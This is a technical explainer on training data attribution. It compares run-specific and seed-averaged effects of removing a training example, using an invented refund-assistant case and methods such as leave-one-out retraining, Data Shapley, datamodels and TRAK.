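# Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data: one training run or the average over retraining

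## Two questions about one training example

Training data attribution relates a trained model's behaviour to the examples in its training set. In a typical case, a company's support assistant tells a customer that refunds are open for ninety days when the limit is thirty, and an engineer asks which training example is responsible. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits every such inquiry into a behaviour to explain, a unit of training data to trace it to (a word, an example or a whole dataset) and a measure of influence that connects them. The engineer already has the behaviour and the unit, but the measure of influence is harder to define because training involves chance.

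A neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in small batches. After each batch, an optimiser moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples in that batch. The initial weights and the order of examples across batches are random. Training often also uses dropout, which switches off randomly picked parts of the network at each step. A seed, the number from which a computer generates its pseudo-random numbers, fixes all of these random choices.

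The choices matter because the loss of a modern network has many low points, and different starting weights and data orders can lead to different ones, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes. Two training runs with the same data and code therefore end in different models. One may get the refund period wrong and the other right. So the engineer's question can mean "what did this example do in the run that produced our model?" or "what does this example do, on average, when someone trains a model on this data?"

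### The two effects defined

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight in a list w, separate from the weights inside the network. A weight of 1 means the example takes part as usual, 0 leaves it out, and a value in between scales down its contribution to the loss. Training and measurement together then form one function from w to the behaviour measure, here the probability that the assistant gives the faulty answer. The random choices s are a second input, which makes the function f(w, s). Settings such as the learning rate also affect the result, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives them their own symbol, but they stay fixed in what follows.

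Let w⁺ be the list with 1 in every place, and w⁻ the same list with 0 for the example under suspicion. Then:

run-specific effect in run s = f(w⁺, s) − f(w⁻, s)

averaged effect = the mean of f(w⁺, s) − f(w⁻, s) over all s

A positive value means that the example makes the faulty answer more likely. Papers differ on the sign. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the order used above. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) subtracts the measure with the example from the measure without it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a version of the run-specific effect in which the example is removed from a single training step. The signs in these last two papers need to be flipped before their values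 are compared with the others.

The run-specific effect assumes that s can be repeated with one example removed. This requires deciding how to handle the gap left in the batch. Even a faithful repeat will differ slightly because of rounding and the behaviour of graphics processors, but Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these differences are small compared with the errors of the attribution methods themselves.

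For some models the distinction makes no difference. In an ordinary linear regression, the squared error normally has one lowest point, and the fit reaches it from any starting point and with any order of the data, so f does not depend on s. The field inherited its statistical tools from settings like this. The best known is the influence function, the derivative of the behaviour measure with respect to an example's weight. Its classical derivation assumes that the data lead to one best model. Large language models violate this assumption because their loss has many low points and their training often stops after a single pass through the data, well before it settles in any of them.

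### Five runs of an invented case

Suppose the engineer suspects one example, an old policy page, and can train the model five times with it and five times without it. Each run with the page is paired with a run without it that uses the same random choices. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Probability of the faulty answer, with the example | Without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
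| 1 (deployed) | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.42 | +0.01 |

If these five runs are the whole population of runs, the policy page raises the chance of a wrong refund answer by an average of one percentage point, so it hardly tends to cause wrong answers. In the deployed model, however, the page accounts for 40 percentage points of the 70 per cent chance of a wrong answer. Both figures are correct. The average is small because the page made a wrong answer less likely in runs 2 and 4, which almost cancels its effect in the other runs.

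The table also shows why a quick check can mislead. Suppose an engineer deletes the page, retrains once with a new seed and compares the result with the deployed model. If the retrained model is that of run 2 without the page, the difference is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, which is neither the run-specific effect nor the averaged one. Comparing the deployed model with the average of many retrainings without the page doesn't isolate either effect. The difference is then 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28, which mixes the page's effect with random variation between runs, since run 1 would have come out 12 points below the average even without the page. Nguyen and colleagues consider this type of comparison, with the deployed model fixed and the retrained one random, because people apply attribution to a specific model in practice. But in their own analysis, they let both models vary and study the removal effect as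 a random quantity with a mean and a variance.

The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means (0.43 − 0.42 in the table), so five runs with the page and five unrelated runs without it still give an unbiased estimate of the averaged effect. This estimate is usually noisier than one from paired runs if the pairs would have shared some random variation. Estimating the run-specific effect, however, requires the particular pair of runs that shares s.

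### How well a prediction from the data can do

Retraining for every suspect example is too expensive for a large model, so attribution methods predict the outcome instead. Ilyas and Engstrom ask how accurate such a prediction can be when it rests on the data alone. Let p(w) be the predicted behaviour measure for the data weights w, and m(w) the true mean of f(w, s) over the random choices. Then

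mean of (p(w) − f(w, s))² = (p(w) − m(w))² + mean of (f(w, s) − m(w))²

This follows from writing the error p(w) − f(w, s) as (p(w) − m(w)) + (m(w) − f(w, s)) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero over seeds, because p(w) − m(w) is the same for every seed and m(w) − f(w, s) averages to zero by the definition of m(w). The average squared error is therefore the sum of a reducible error, which a better method can bring down to zero by predicting the mean, and an irreducible error, which is the variance that the random choices produce.

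The column of the table without the policy page has a mean of 0.42. A method that predicts 0.50 has a reducible error of 0.08² = 0.0064, and the column's variance adds 0.0056, for a total of 0.0120. A perfect method predicts 0.42 and still has an error of 0.0056, a typical miss of about 7 percentage points. The same algebra applies to the removal effect, but the errors are larger. The best prediction from the data alone is +0.01 for every run, which misses by about 25 points in a typical run and by 39 in the deployed one.

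Once the random choices are fixed, the second term is zero. Run 1 without the page always gives 0.30, and a method that takes that run's random choices into account could in principle predict this value exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom pose the run-specific question, which they call single-model data attribution, because the outcome then varies only with the data weights and so could in principle be predicted perfectly.

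They also describe the irreducible part as fundamentally unattributable to data, which goes a little too far. The data cannot explain why one seed comes out above the mean and another below it, but they do affect how widely the seeds scatter. In the table, adding the policy page raises the standard deviation from about 7 points to about 17 but barely changes the mean.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues built their framework around this possibility. They treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of models that depends on the dataset, and they call an example influential if removing it changes the distribution of the behaviour measure. They can quantify that change by the shift in the mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which compares the two distributions as a whole. In a small synthetic regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect by Wasserstein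 distance moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more. Removing a different example shifted the mean most. They found similar examples in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where they predicted a large change in variance and a small one in the mean, and actual retraining confirmed this. These small problems do not show how common such examples are in a language model's training data, but they do show that an example with an average effect near zero may still be influential.

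### From single runs to the average, and not back

Averaging the run-specific effects over all seeds gives the averaged effect, but the average does not determine the run-specific effects. For example, the five values in the table have a mean of +0.01, and so would five runs of +0.01 each. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that single-model attribution is in this sense the harder problem, because a perfect solution to it would also give a perfect solution to the averaged one.

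The argument applies to perfect methods, but real ones give approximate scores for a handful of runs. Averaging reduces errors that differ between runs but not errors that all runs share, and each extra run requires training the model again. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy shapes the values of language models, computed run-specific scores under five seeds and pooled them for its general findings. It accepted an individual document's rank only where a substantial fraction of the seeds reproduced it.

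Many researchers have aimed to measure the average from the start. Bae and colleagues define an example's attribution score as its importance for the expected value of the behaviour measure over the random choices in training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, object to this averaging in work on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among contributors. Shapley scores computed by repeated retraining are identical for every model the algorithm could have produced, so they cannot single out what an example contributed to the model in use. One can treat them as an approximation to that contribution, but Wang and colleagues warn that the two may differ considerably when training is sensitive to initial weights and data order. They still recommend retraining for understanding the learning process in general.

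### Testing scores against retraining

Whichever effect a method targets, someone has to check its scores against models that were in fact trained on different data. Removing one example at a time is a poor test, since each removal costs a full training and usually changes very little. The common alternative is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests many removals together:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each of the same size. In the version of Ilyas and Engstrom, each subset leaves out a fixed share of the examples, such as 1 per cent.
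2. For each subset, train a model on it and record the behaviour measure. Separately, predict that measure from the attribution scores, without using the retrained model.
3. Rank the subsets by the recorded values and again by the predicted ones, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

The prediction in step 2 is usually a plain sum, which is why the score is called "linear". If a subset leaves out two examples with estimated removal effects of +0.02 and −0.05, the predicted measure is its value on the full data minus 0.02 plus 0.05. A sum cannot represent interactions between examples. For instance, removing either of two near-duplicates may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot. The test is also lenient about scale because it uses ranks, so a method whose predictions are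 ten times too large can still reach an LDS of 1.

Researchers compute the LDS for one question at a time and then take the mean or median over many. The value they record in step 2 varies. For the averaged effect, Bae and colleagues trained on each of 100 subsets 5 to 100 times with different random choices and recorded the mean, which required 500 to 10,000 training runs per experimental setting. With too few repetitions, the noise left in that mean lowers the score of even a perfect method. For the run-specific effect, one training run per subset is enough if it repeats the random choices of the original run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathaMAGICal* for short stretches of a small language model's training. They restarted from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, with 48 different subsets of the data and compared predicted with observed changes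 in loss on eight test questions. A high LDS in such a test doesn't show that the predictions would hold for a run with a different seed, only that they are accurate for the run under study.

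## What is held fixed when an example is removed from a run

The run-specific effect is the difference between a finished run and a second run that uses the same random choices but lacks one example. This definition doesn't fully specify the second run. When the engineer removes the old policy page, she leaves a gap in the batch that contained it. She has to decide what, if anything, to put there, and how much of the rest of training to repeat exactly.

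### What counts as the same run

The simplest option is to leave the removed example's place in the batch empty. At each step, Ilyas and Engstrom's formula multiplies each example's gradient (the change it contributes to the model's weights) by that example's data weight, then adds up the results across the batch. An example with a data weight of 0 adds nothing, and the others keep their places. If the training code averages over the remaining examples instead, each of the other 255 in a batch of 256 counts about 0.4 per cent more. Putting a different example in the empty place keeps the batch at full size, but the comparison then measures the effect of replacing the example rather than removing it.

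Training may also go through the data several times. A weight of 0 in the formula removes the page from every pass, whereas Wang, Song and colleagues remove an example from a single step. If the model trains on the page again a thousand steps later, removing it from only one step may have little effect even though the page matters a lot.

Deleting the page from the data file and rerunning the script with the same seed usually changes far more than one example. The random number generator now shuffles a shorter list, so an example from batch 40 may move to batch 900. Dropout can also change, because the generator produces its numbers in sequence and a smaller batch uses fewer of them. Keeping the page in the file with a weight of 0 avoids both problems.

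Even "the same seed" can be ambiguous. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the order of the data, so runs with three different seeds used the examples in the same order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order, separately and together, training a language model with 300 million parameters five times in each setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs give rough estimates, but these suggest that a rerun with the original weights and a new data order differs from the original almost as much as a completely new run does.

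The last decision is whether to reproduce the hardware's rounding errors exactly. These errors mattered little in the tests by Deng, Hu and colleagues, so reproducing them is mostly useful for proving that nothing else changed.

### What the matching of runs affects

Filling the gap left by the removed page instead of leaving it empty, or removing one occurrence of the page instead of all, changes what the second model trains on. This can change both the averaged effect and the run-specific effect. Repeating the initial weights, data order and dropout only determines which run without the page is compared with which run with it. The run-specific effect depends on this pairing, but the averaged effect does not, because it is a difference between two means.

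Suppose the engineer in the invented refund case pairs each run that included the page with the next-numbered run that left it out, and pairs run 5 with run 1. The five differences become +0.20, −0.20, −0.05, −0.10 and +0.20. Their mean is still +0.01, but the page's apparent effect in the deployed model drops from 40 points to 20. The standard deviation of the differences also falls, from about 25 points to about 16, so the variance of the removal effect that Nguyen and colleagues study depends on the pairing too. Pairing doesn't affect the changes in distribution that Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure, because those are found by comparing all the runs with an example to all the runs without it.

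A run-specific effect always assumes a particular way of matching the run with the example to the run without it. Keeping the initial weights and batches the same and setting the example's weight in the loss to 0 is a natural choice because it changes so little else. It is still a convention, and two people who use different conventions can correctly get different numbers for the same page and the same deployed model.

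An unmatched comparison is more misleading when scores vary more between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds, which set the data order and the starting values of the trained weights. The benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, including several they had already written up as findings. Three runs are too few to estimate the typical spread well, and the paper's 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Still, the example shows that if someone deletes a document, retrains with a new seed and sees the score drop by seven points, the drop proves nothing about the document.

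The scatter also depends on which behaviour is measured. In the same three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The scatter depends on how much of their training the runs share, too. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeated only the last stage of fine-tuning from one starting point, and accuracy on a set of trivia questions was 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 per cent. As they point out, these figures don't include the variation that the earlier stages would add.

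### Different training processes, different rankings

Even without randomness, there is more than one way to ask what a model would do without an example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define an influence by three things: the behaviour to explain, the intervention on the example (such as removing it or raising its weight), and the training process that turns the intervention into a changed model. The training process includes how random choices are matched and whether the changed training starts from the initial weights or the finished model.

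They tested how much the process matters on a simple classifier of clothing images, a logistic regression whose loss has exactly one lowest point, so different seeds can't explain any disagreement between the rankings. Starting from the finished model, they ranked 1,000 training examples by how much one extra training step on each would change the loss on a test image, then ranked them again using five extra steps. For a third ranking, they used the curvature of the loss to compute how the model would respond if an example's weight changed very slightly and training settled at the new lowest point.

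Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair of examples the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. The rankings from one step and five steps were almost the same, with a tau of 0.957. Those from one step and full settling had a tau of 0.043, barely better than chance. A small convolutional network produced nearly the same figures, 0.970 and 0.058. An example that would push the finished model hard in one step may matter little once all the other examples have pulled the model back, so the low agreement does not mean that one ranking is a poor estimate of the other.

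The type of intervention also mattered. In the logistic regression, ranking examples by the effect of removing them and by the effect of a tiny increase in their weight gave a tau of 0.980, but this fell to 0.771 when the increase was ten thousand times larger. In the convolutional network, tau was close to zero for both reported sizes of increase. Numerical error may explain that last result, so I would not read much into it. The two effects had the same sign for only 5 to 11 per cent of the examples, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

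### When a tiny change sends training elsewhere

Attribution methods usually estimate how the model responds to a small change in an example's weight and extrapolate to full removal. This only works if training is smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom require that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative of the behaviour measure with respect to those weights. Roughly speaking, doubling a small change in weight should double its effect.

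Suppose that raising the policy page's weight from 1 to 1.01 in the deployed run makes the faulty answer 0.4 points more likely, and raising it to 1.02 makes it 0.8 points more likely. Extending this line down to a weight of 0 gives a removal effect of +0.40, the correct value in the invented table. Suppose instead that the first increase adds 15 points and the second takes away 8. Training is then reaching a different solution each time, and these values can't be used to estimate the effect of removing the page. The run-specific effect is still +0.40, since the run without the page ends in one definite model, but the engineer has to train that model to measure it.

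Many standard training procedures are not smooth. For these, Ilyas and Engstrom argue, no method that adds up a score for each example can predict well, and nearly all known methods do so. They name two remedies:

- Change the training procedure to a smooth variant. Such variants exist for language models and image classifiers, among others, but finding one can take work.
- Train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. They found that this was enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the scores then cover only the data seen after that point.

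The first remedy, a smoother training procedure, has to be chosen before the model is trained. If an engineer retrains a deployed model that way, the run-specific effects they measure belong to a different model. The second remedy can be applied to an existing run if someone saved an early checkpoint, but it ignores any effect the policy page had in the first few hundred steps.

### One row changed in a full pre-training run

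Hardly anyone trains a language model from scratch twice to see what one example did, but Speck and Shepard (2026) did this at a small scale in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 32 times, using eight seeds under four conditions. Each run used about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For each seed, one run, the twin, used the ordinary data. In each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536.

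The new row contained a 194-token passage inside a fixed surrounding text. The passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer, a similar account of an invented pianist, or random characters. All later batches stayed the same. For each seed, the four runs had bit-for-bit identical weights just before the replacement, so any later difference came from that one row. Because the new row replaced an old one, the experiment measures the effect of swapping a single occurrence, not of removing it without a replacement.

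To gauge the size of the effect, Speck and Shepard compared it with the difference between twins with different seeds. They measured the distance between the two sets of final weights, the similarity of the networks' internal activations, and a "loss barrier". To calculate the barrier, they mixed two models' weights in varying proportions and measured how far the mixtures' loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. A low barrier suggests that both models lie in the same low-loss region.

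| Comparison at the end of training | One row replaced, same seed | Ordinary data, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 |
| Similarity of activations, range over layers | 0.937 to 0.997 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

Removing one row out of about 2.4 million moved the weights 44 per cent as far as changing the seed did, but produced only 3 per cent of the barrier. The 44 per cent is a lower bound, because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which inflates the distance between seeds. This probably inflates the barrier between seeds too, so the 3 per cent may also be too low. Still, distance in weights is a poor guide to how much an example changed the model's behaviour.

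The content of the replacement text also had little effect on how far a changed run diverged from its twin. Random characters and fluent prose produced much the same curve when the difference in training loss was plotted over time. The difference was less than 0.0001 ten steps after the replacement, grew to 0.01 by about step 300, and shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. The more than hundredfold growth shows how sensitive training is to a small disturbance, but determining whether training was smooth would require runs with changes of several sizes.

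The models learned the passages at first. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models that had seen the invented pianist's story predicted it better than those that had seen the drummer's, by 0.039 nats (the unit of the loss). On the drummer's story, the second group did better by 0.044 nats. Both differences appeared in all eight seeds, but neither was detectable at the end of training.

The null result for the pianist is more informative than the one for the drummer. For the pianist, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025, so it would probably have detected an effect that had kept its early size. For the drummer, the difference had to be 0.079 to give the same chance of detection. That is well above the early effect, so the experiment could not reliably show whether the model had forgotten that passage.

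The main test, which Speck and Shepard had fixed in advance, compared the barriers that resulted from the true and the invented passage. They differed by 0.007, below the 0.032 needed for reliable detection. The loss on unseen text did not differ detectably either. These results only cover the effect of the passage's content, and replacing the row could still have had an effect. One of the clearest differences at the end was between the twins and models tested on a passage they had never seen. It was 0.052 nats and had the same sign in all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute it to a drift that the changed runs share. A run-specific effect can thus be real without reflecting anything the model learned from the example's content.

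These results come from one small model, one pair of stories and one point in training. A passage that appears many times, or in the last steps of training, could easily have a larger effect on the final model.

### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cases discussed so far, the later data often depend on what the model learned from an earlier example. The model writes answers, receives rewards for them and trains on the results, so removing one answer from training also changes the answers it writes afterwards.

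*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to treat the data that come after the suspect answer. One can replay the log, training the changed model on exactly the answers and rewards that the original run produced, or let the changed model generate new data from that point on. In both cases the model still produces the suspect answer but does not learn from it. Rege attributes effects to a single occurrence of a text, because the same text has a different role at another stage of training.

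The two treatments can give opposite answers. Suppose the support assistant gives the wrong refund period once, a customer rates the reply highly, and training on this exchange raises the chance of a wrong answer from 50 to 80 per cent. In the next round, a supervisor corrects the assistant if it is wrong, which cuts that chance to a tenth of its previous value. If the assistant is right, the chance stays the same.

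With a replayed log, learning from the bad first reply raises the final chance of a wrong answer from 5 to 8 per cent if the log contains a correction, and from 50 to 80 per cent if it doesn't. But an assistant that is wrong more often is also corrected more often. If the second round is run afresh, learning from the first reply lowers the expected final chance of a wrong answer by about five percentage points, from 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 27.5 per cent to 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 22.4 per cent.

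These numbers are invented, but Rege proves that such a reversal can occur in a two-round bandit problem, where a learner picks one of two options each round and sees only that option's reward. A second proof shows that the results of replaying every possible log, together with each log's original probability, are not always enough to work out the effect with fresh data, because they don't show how the changed learner would alter those probabilities.

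Rege's fresh-data effect also falls between the run-specific and the averaged effect, because it keeps the run's actual history up to the suspect occurrence and averages over what could happen afterwards. Fixing the random numbers used to sample the later answers would make it specific to one run, though the changed model could still produce different answers from the same random numbers.

Rege shows that the gap between replay and fresh data shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small enough and the learner keeps a reasonable chance of picking either option. Logged data can also stand in for fresh data if the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. One then gives more weight to logs that the changed learner would have been more likely to produce. Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts with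 a fixed grader seems to meet these conditions, but the reweighting multiplies a ratio of probabilities for every later answer, so over a long run the result would probably be too noisy to use. Rege's worked cases are small bandits, so it remains open how far replay and fresh data diverge for a language model.

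## Measuring an example's effect across many retrainings

An engineer can estimate the averaged effect by training some models with the example and some without, then comparing the two groups' average behaviour. The drawback is that this takes many models, and several of the best-known attribution methods began as ways to reduce the number.

### Repeated leave-one-out and its cost

The direct method trains R models on the full data and another R on the data without the example, all with fresh random choices s:

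estimated averaged effect = mean of f(w⁺, s) over R runs − mean of f(w⁻, s) over R other runs

Suppose the behaviour measure has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, with or without the example. An estimate from R models trained with the example and R trained without it then has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(2σ²/R). If σ is 0.1 and the engineer wants a standard error of 0.005, she needs R = 2 × 0.1² / 0.005² = 800, or 800 models with the policy page and 800 without it. Even then, an effect of one percentage point is only two standard errors from zero.

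Pairing runs can reduce the number of models needed. If each run without the page uses the same random choices as a run with it, and the two results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, 80 pairs (160 models) give the same standard error as 1,600 unpaired models.

A correlation of 0.9 means that a seed which gives a high value with the example almost always gives a high value without it. This is plausible if training is smooth and the example matters little. There are at least three situations in which nobody should count on it:

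- The engineer deletes the page from the data file, which reshuffles the batches.
- Training is so sensitive that a small change sends it to a different solution.
- The example itself has opposite effects in different runs.

The invented refund table is an extreme case of the last problem. Its two columns have a correlation of −0.98, because the policy page raises the chance of a wrong answer where it would have been low and lowers it where it would have been high. Pairing makes the estimate less precise here, because the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with 19 for two unrelated runs. A pilot with ten or twenty pairs would show a correlation this strongly negative before anyone started training hundreds.

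The same formula gives the spread of the run-specific effects, σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 0.1, the spread is 0.045 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 for a correlation of zero. Pairing therefore saves the most retraining when an example has roughly the same effect in every run. When the run-specific effects differ widely, the average takes many retrainings to estimate and is a poor guide to the example's effect on the deployed model.

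Noise of this kind explains why researchers who removed single examples and retrained found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes, a result that once looked like a failure of attribution methods. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed single examples from the training data of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. But when they averaged over more seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means rose, approaching 90 per cent with hundreds of seeds. They had chosen the seeds for the two groups of models independently, so the result didn't depend on pairing. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's influence through every training step. The network trained for only 580 steps, so they could repeat the training hundreds of times, which would take too much compute for a large language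 model.

### One set of models for every example

Repeated leave-one-out is also wasteful, because 800 models trained without the policy page can't be used to measure the effect of any other page. Checking 1,000 candidate pages this way would take 800 models trained on all the data and 800,000 trained with one page missing.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each model on a random subset of the data. Every model then counts as a run with the examples in its subset and as a run without all the others:

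subsampled influence of example i = mean of f over models whose subset contains i − mean of f over models whose subset lacks i

Suppose an engineer trains 2,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. About 1,400 of them will have trained on any given example, and about 600 will not. If σ is still 0.1, the standard error for each example is 0.1 × √(1/1400 + 1/600), or about 0.0049, and the same 2,000 models can be used for every example. The actual standard error will be somewhat higher because the models also differ in the rest of their data. Feldman and Zhang used this method to find memorised examples, which a classifier tends to label correctly only if it trained on them.

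Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, averages over subsets of every size. Let V(S) be the behaviour measure of a model trained on the subset S (they used performance on test data), and let n be the number of examples. Then

Shapley value of i = (1/n) × sum over all subsets S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S drawn from the other examples, so each size gets the same total weight. In practice, one puts the examples in random order, trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, and credits each example with the change in performance it brings. The average over many orders approaches the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou cut an order short once performance is close to its level on the full data, since the remaining examples can then add little. The values of all examples add up to the difference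 in performance between training on everything and training on nothing, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data.

The average marginal effect of Lin and colleagues (2022) is a more general version. It is the mean of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over random subsets S of the other examples. To form each subset, one draws a probability p from a chosen distribution and includes each of the other examples with that probability. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is exactly the Shapley value. If p is always one half, every subset is equally likely and the mean is the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. Wang and Jia (2023), in *Data Banzhaf*, prefer the Banzhaf value because randomness in training can make rankings of data very inconsistent. Lin and colleagues estimate the effects of all examples together with a regression that assumes only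 a few examples matter, which greatly reduces the number of models needed.

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a regression too. They train m models on random subsets S₁ to S_m, record the behaviour measure f_j of each, and find the list of coefficients β, one per example, that minimises

(1/m) × sum over j of (β · 1_j − f_j)² + λ × sum over i of |βᵢ|

The list 1_j has a 1 for each example in S_j and a 0 for every other example, so β · 1_j is the sum of the coefficients of the examples in that subset. The second term is a penalty with strength λ that pushes most coefficients to zero. Without this penalty, and if each example enters a subset independently of the others, the coefficients approach the subsampled influences as the number of models grows. The regression usually needs fewer models to approximate them well, because it accounts for the other examples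 in each subset instead of treating them as noise.

Accurate datamodel coefficients may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which describes datamodels as an oracle of sorts, very accurate but often too computationally demanding to use. Retraining now mainly serves to check methods that need less computation. The linear datamodeling score, which grew out of datamodels, needs far fewer trained models because it only tests a set of scores and doesn't have to estimate one for every example. Park and colleagues used 500 models per test, five trained on each of 100 random halves of the data.

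### Averaging over seeds and averaging over data

The methods above differ from repeated leave-one-out in more than the compute they need. Repeated leave-one-out averages over the random choices in training and keeps the rest of the data complete, while the other methods also average over possible versions of the rest of the data. This additional averaging changes which effect is being estimated, although people often treat it, like averaging over seeds, as a way of removing noise.

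| | Rest of the data complete | Rest of the data varies |
|---|---|---|
| One set of random choices | Run-specific effect | Shapley value for a single run |
| Average over random choices | Averaged effect | Subsampled influence, Data Shapley, average marginal effect, datamodels |

One can vary the data while keeping the random choices in training fixed, and In-Run Data Shapley divides up the result of a single run. Ordinary Data Shapley averages over both the data and the random choices. Because it averages over different sets of data, it can differ from the effect of removing an example even when training involves no randomness.

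Suppose the refund assistant's data contain two identical copies of the policy page. Training is deterministic, and the chance of a wrong answer is 70 per cent if at least one copy is present and 30 per cent otherwise. Deleting one copy from the full data changes nothing, so its removal effect is zero. In random subsets with 70 per cent of the data, the other copy is missing about 30 per cent of the time. The first copy matters only in those subsets, where it raises the chance of a wrong answer by 0.40, so its subsampled influence is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. Its Shapley value is 0.20, because it comes before the other copy in half of all random orders and adds the whole 0.40 when it does.

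All three numbers are correct, and using more seeds would not reduce the differences between them. An engineer who deletes one copy because its Shapley value is 0.20 will see no improvement. If she relies on the removal effect alone, she will conclude that neither copy matters, although deleting both would lower the chance of a wrong answer by 40 percentage points.

The removal effect can also be larger than the Shapley value. If two pages mislead the assistant only in combination, removing either from the full data lowers the chance of a wrong answer by the whole 40 percentage points, but each has a Shapley value of 0.20. The removal effect is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to delete one page from an otherwise unchanged dataset. Averages over subsets, such as the Shapley value, are better for finding groups of pages that can replace one another.

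### TRAK: cheap scores from several models

TRAK keeps the averaging over models but avoids estimating each example's effect from retraining. Park and colleagues train a handful of models and use each one to score all the examples. For a classifier, the behaviour measure is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives it. The steps are as follows:

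1. Train M models, each on a random subset of the data.
2. For each model and each example, compute the gradient of the behaviour measure, which shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight. Near its final weights, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose inputs are these gradients.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions of numbers to a manageable list φ. With high probability, this nearly preserves the similarities between gradients.
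4. Score the examples as if the model were a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, for which statisticians have long had a good approximation to leave-one-out.
5. Combine the scores of the M models, move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

Before the shrinking in step 5, the scores of all training examples for a test question z are

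[mean over models of φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ] × [mean over models of Q]

The rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of the training examples. The first bracket measures how similar each example's gradient is to the question's gradient, after discounting directions that many examples share. Q is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so examples that the model predicts correctly with near certainty get scores close to zero. Park and colleagues average the two brackets separately, mainly for numerical stability.

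TRAK averages over both seeds and random training subsets. Park and colleagues average over models because the data can't explain differences between seeds, and they train on random subsets to handle duplicates better. They also choose the amount of shrinking that gives the best linear datamodeling score on the trained models. The final scores are therefore tuned to predict average behaviour and should not be read as run-specific effects. To train fewer models, one can use several checkpoints from one run instead, but these share their initial weights and much of their history, so they probably smooth out less of the variation between seeds.

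TRAK did about as well as datamodels in tests on image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, while using on average less than a hundredth of the computation. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show that a handful of training runs would be enough, or affordable, for a modern language model.

Averaging can help other methods that need little compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, before retraining a vision transformer. In one version, they chose the images separately for each seed, using the model trained with that seed. In the other, they removed the images with the worst average scores across ten seeds. Both versions improved test accuracy, but the second did better on average, even though the first retrained each model with the same seed used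 to compute its scores.

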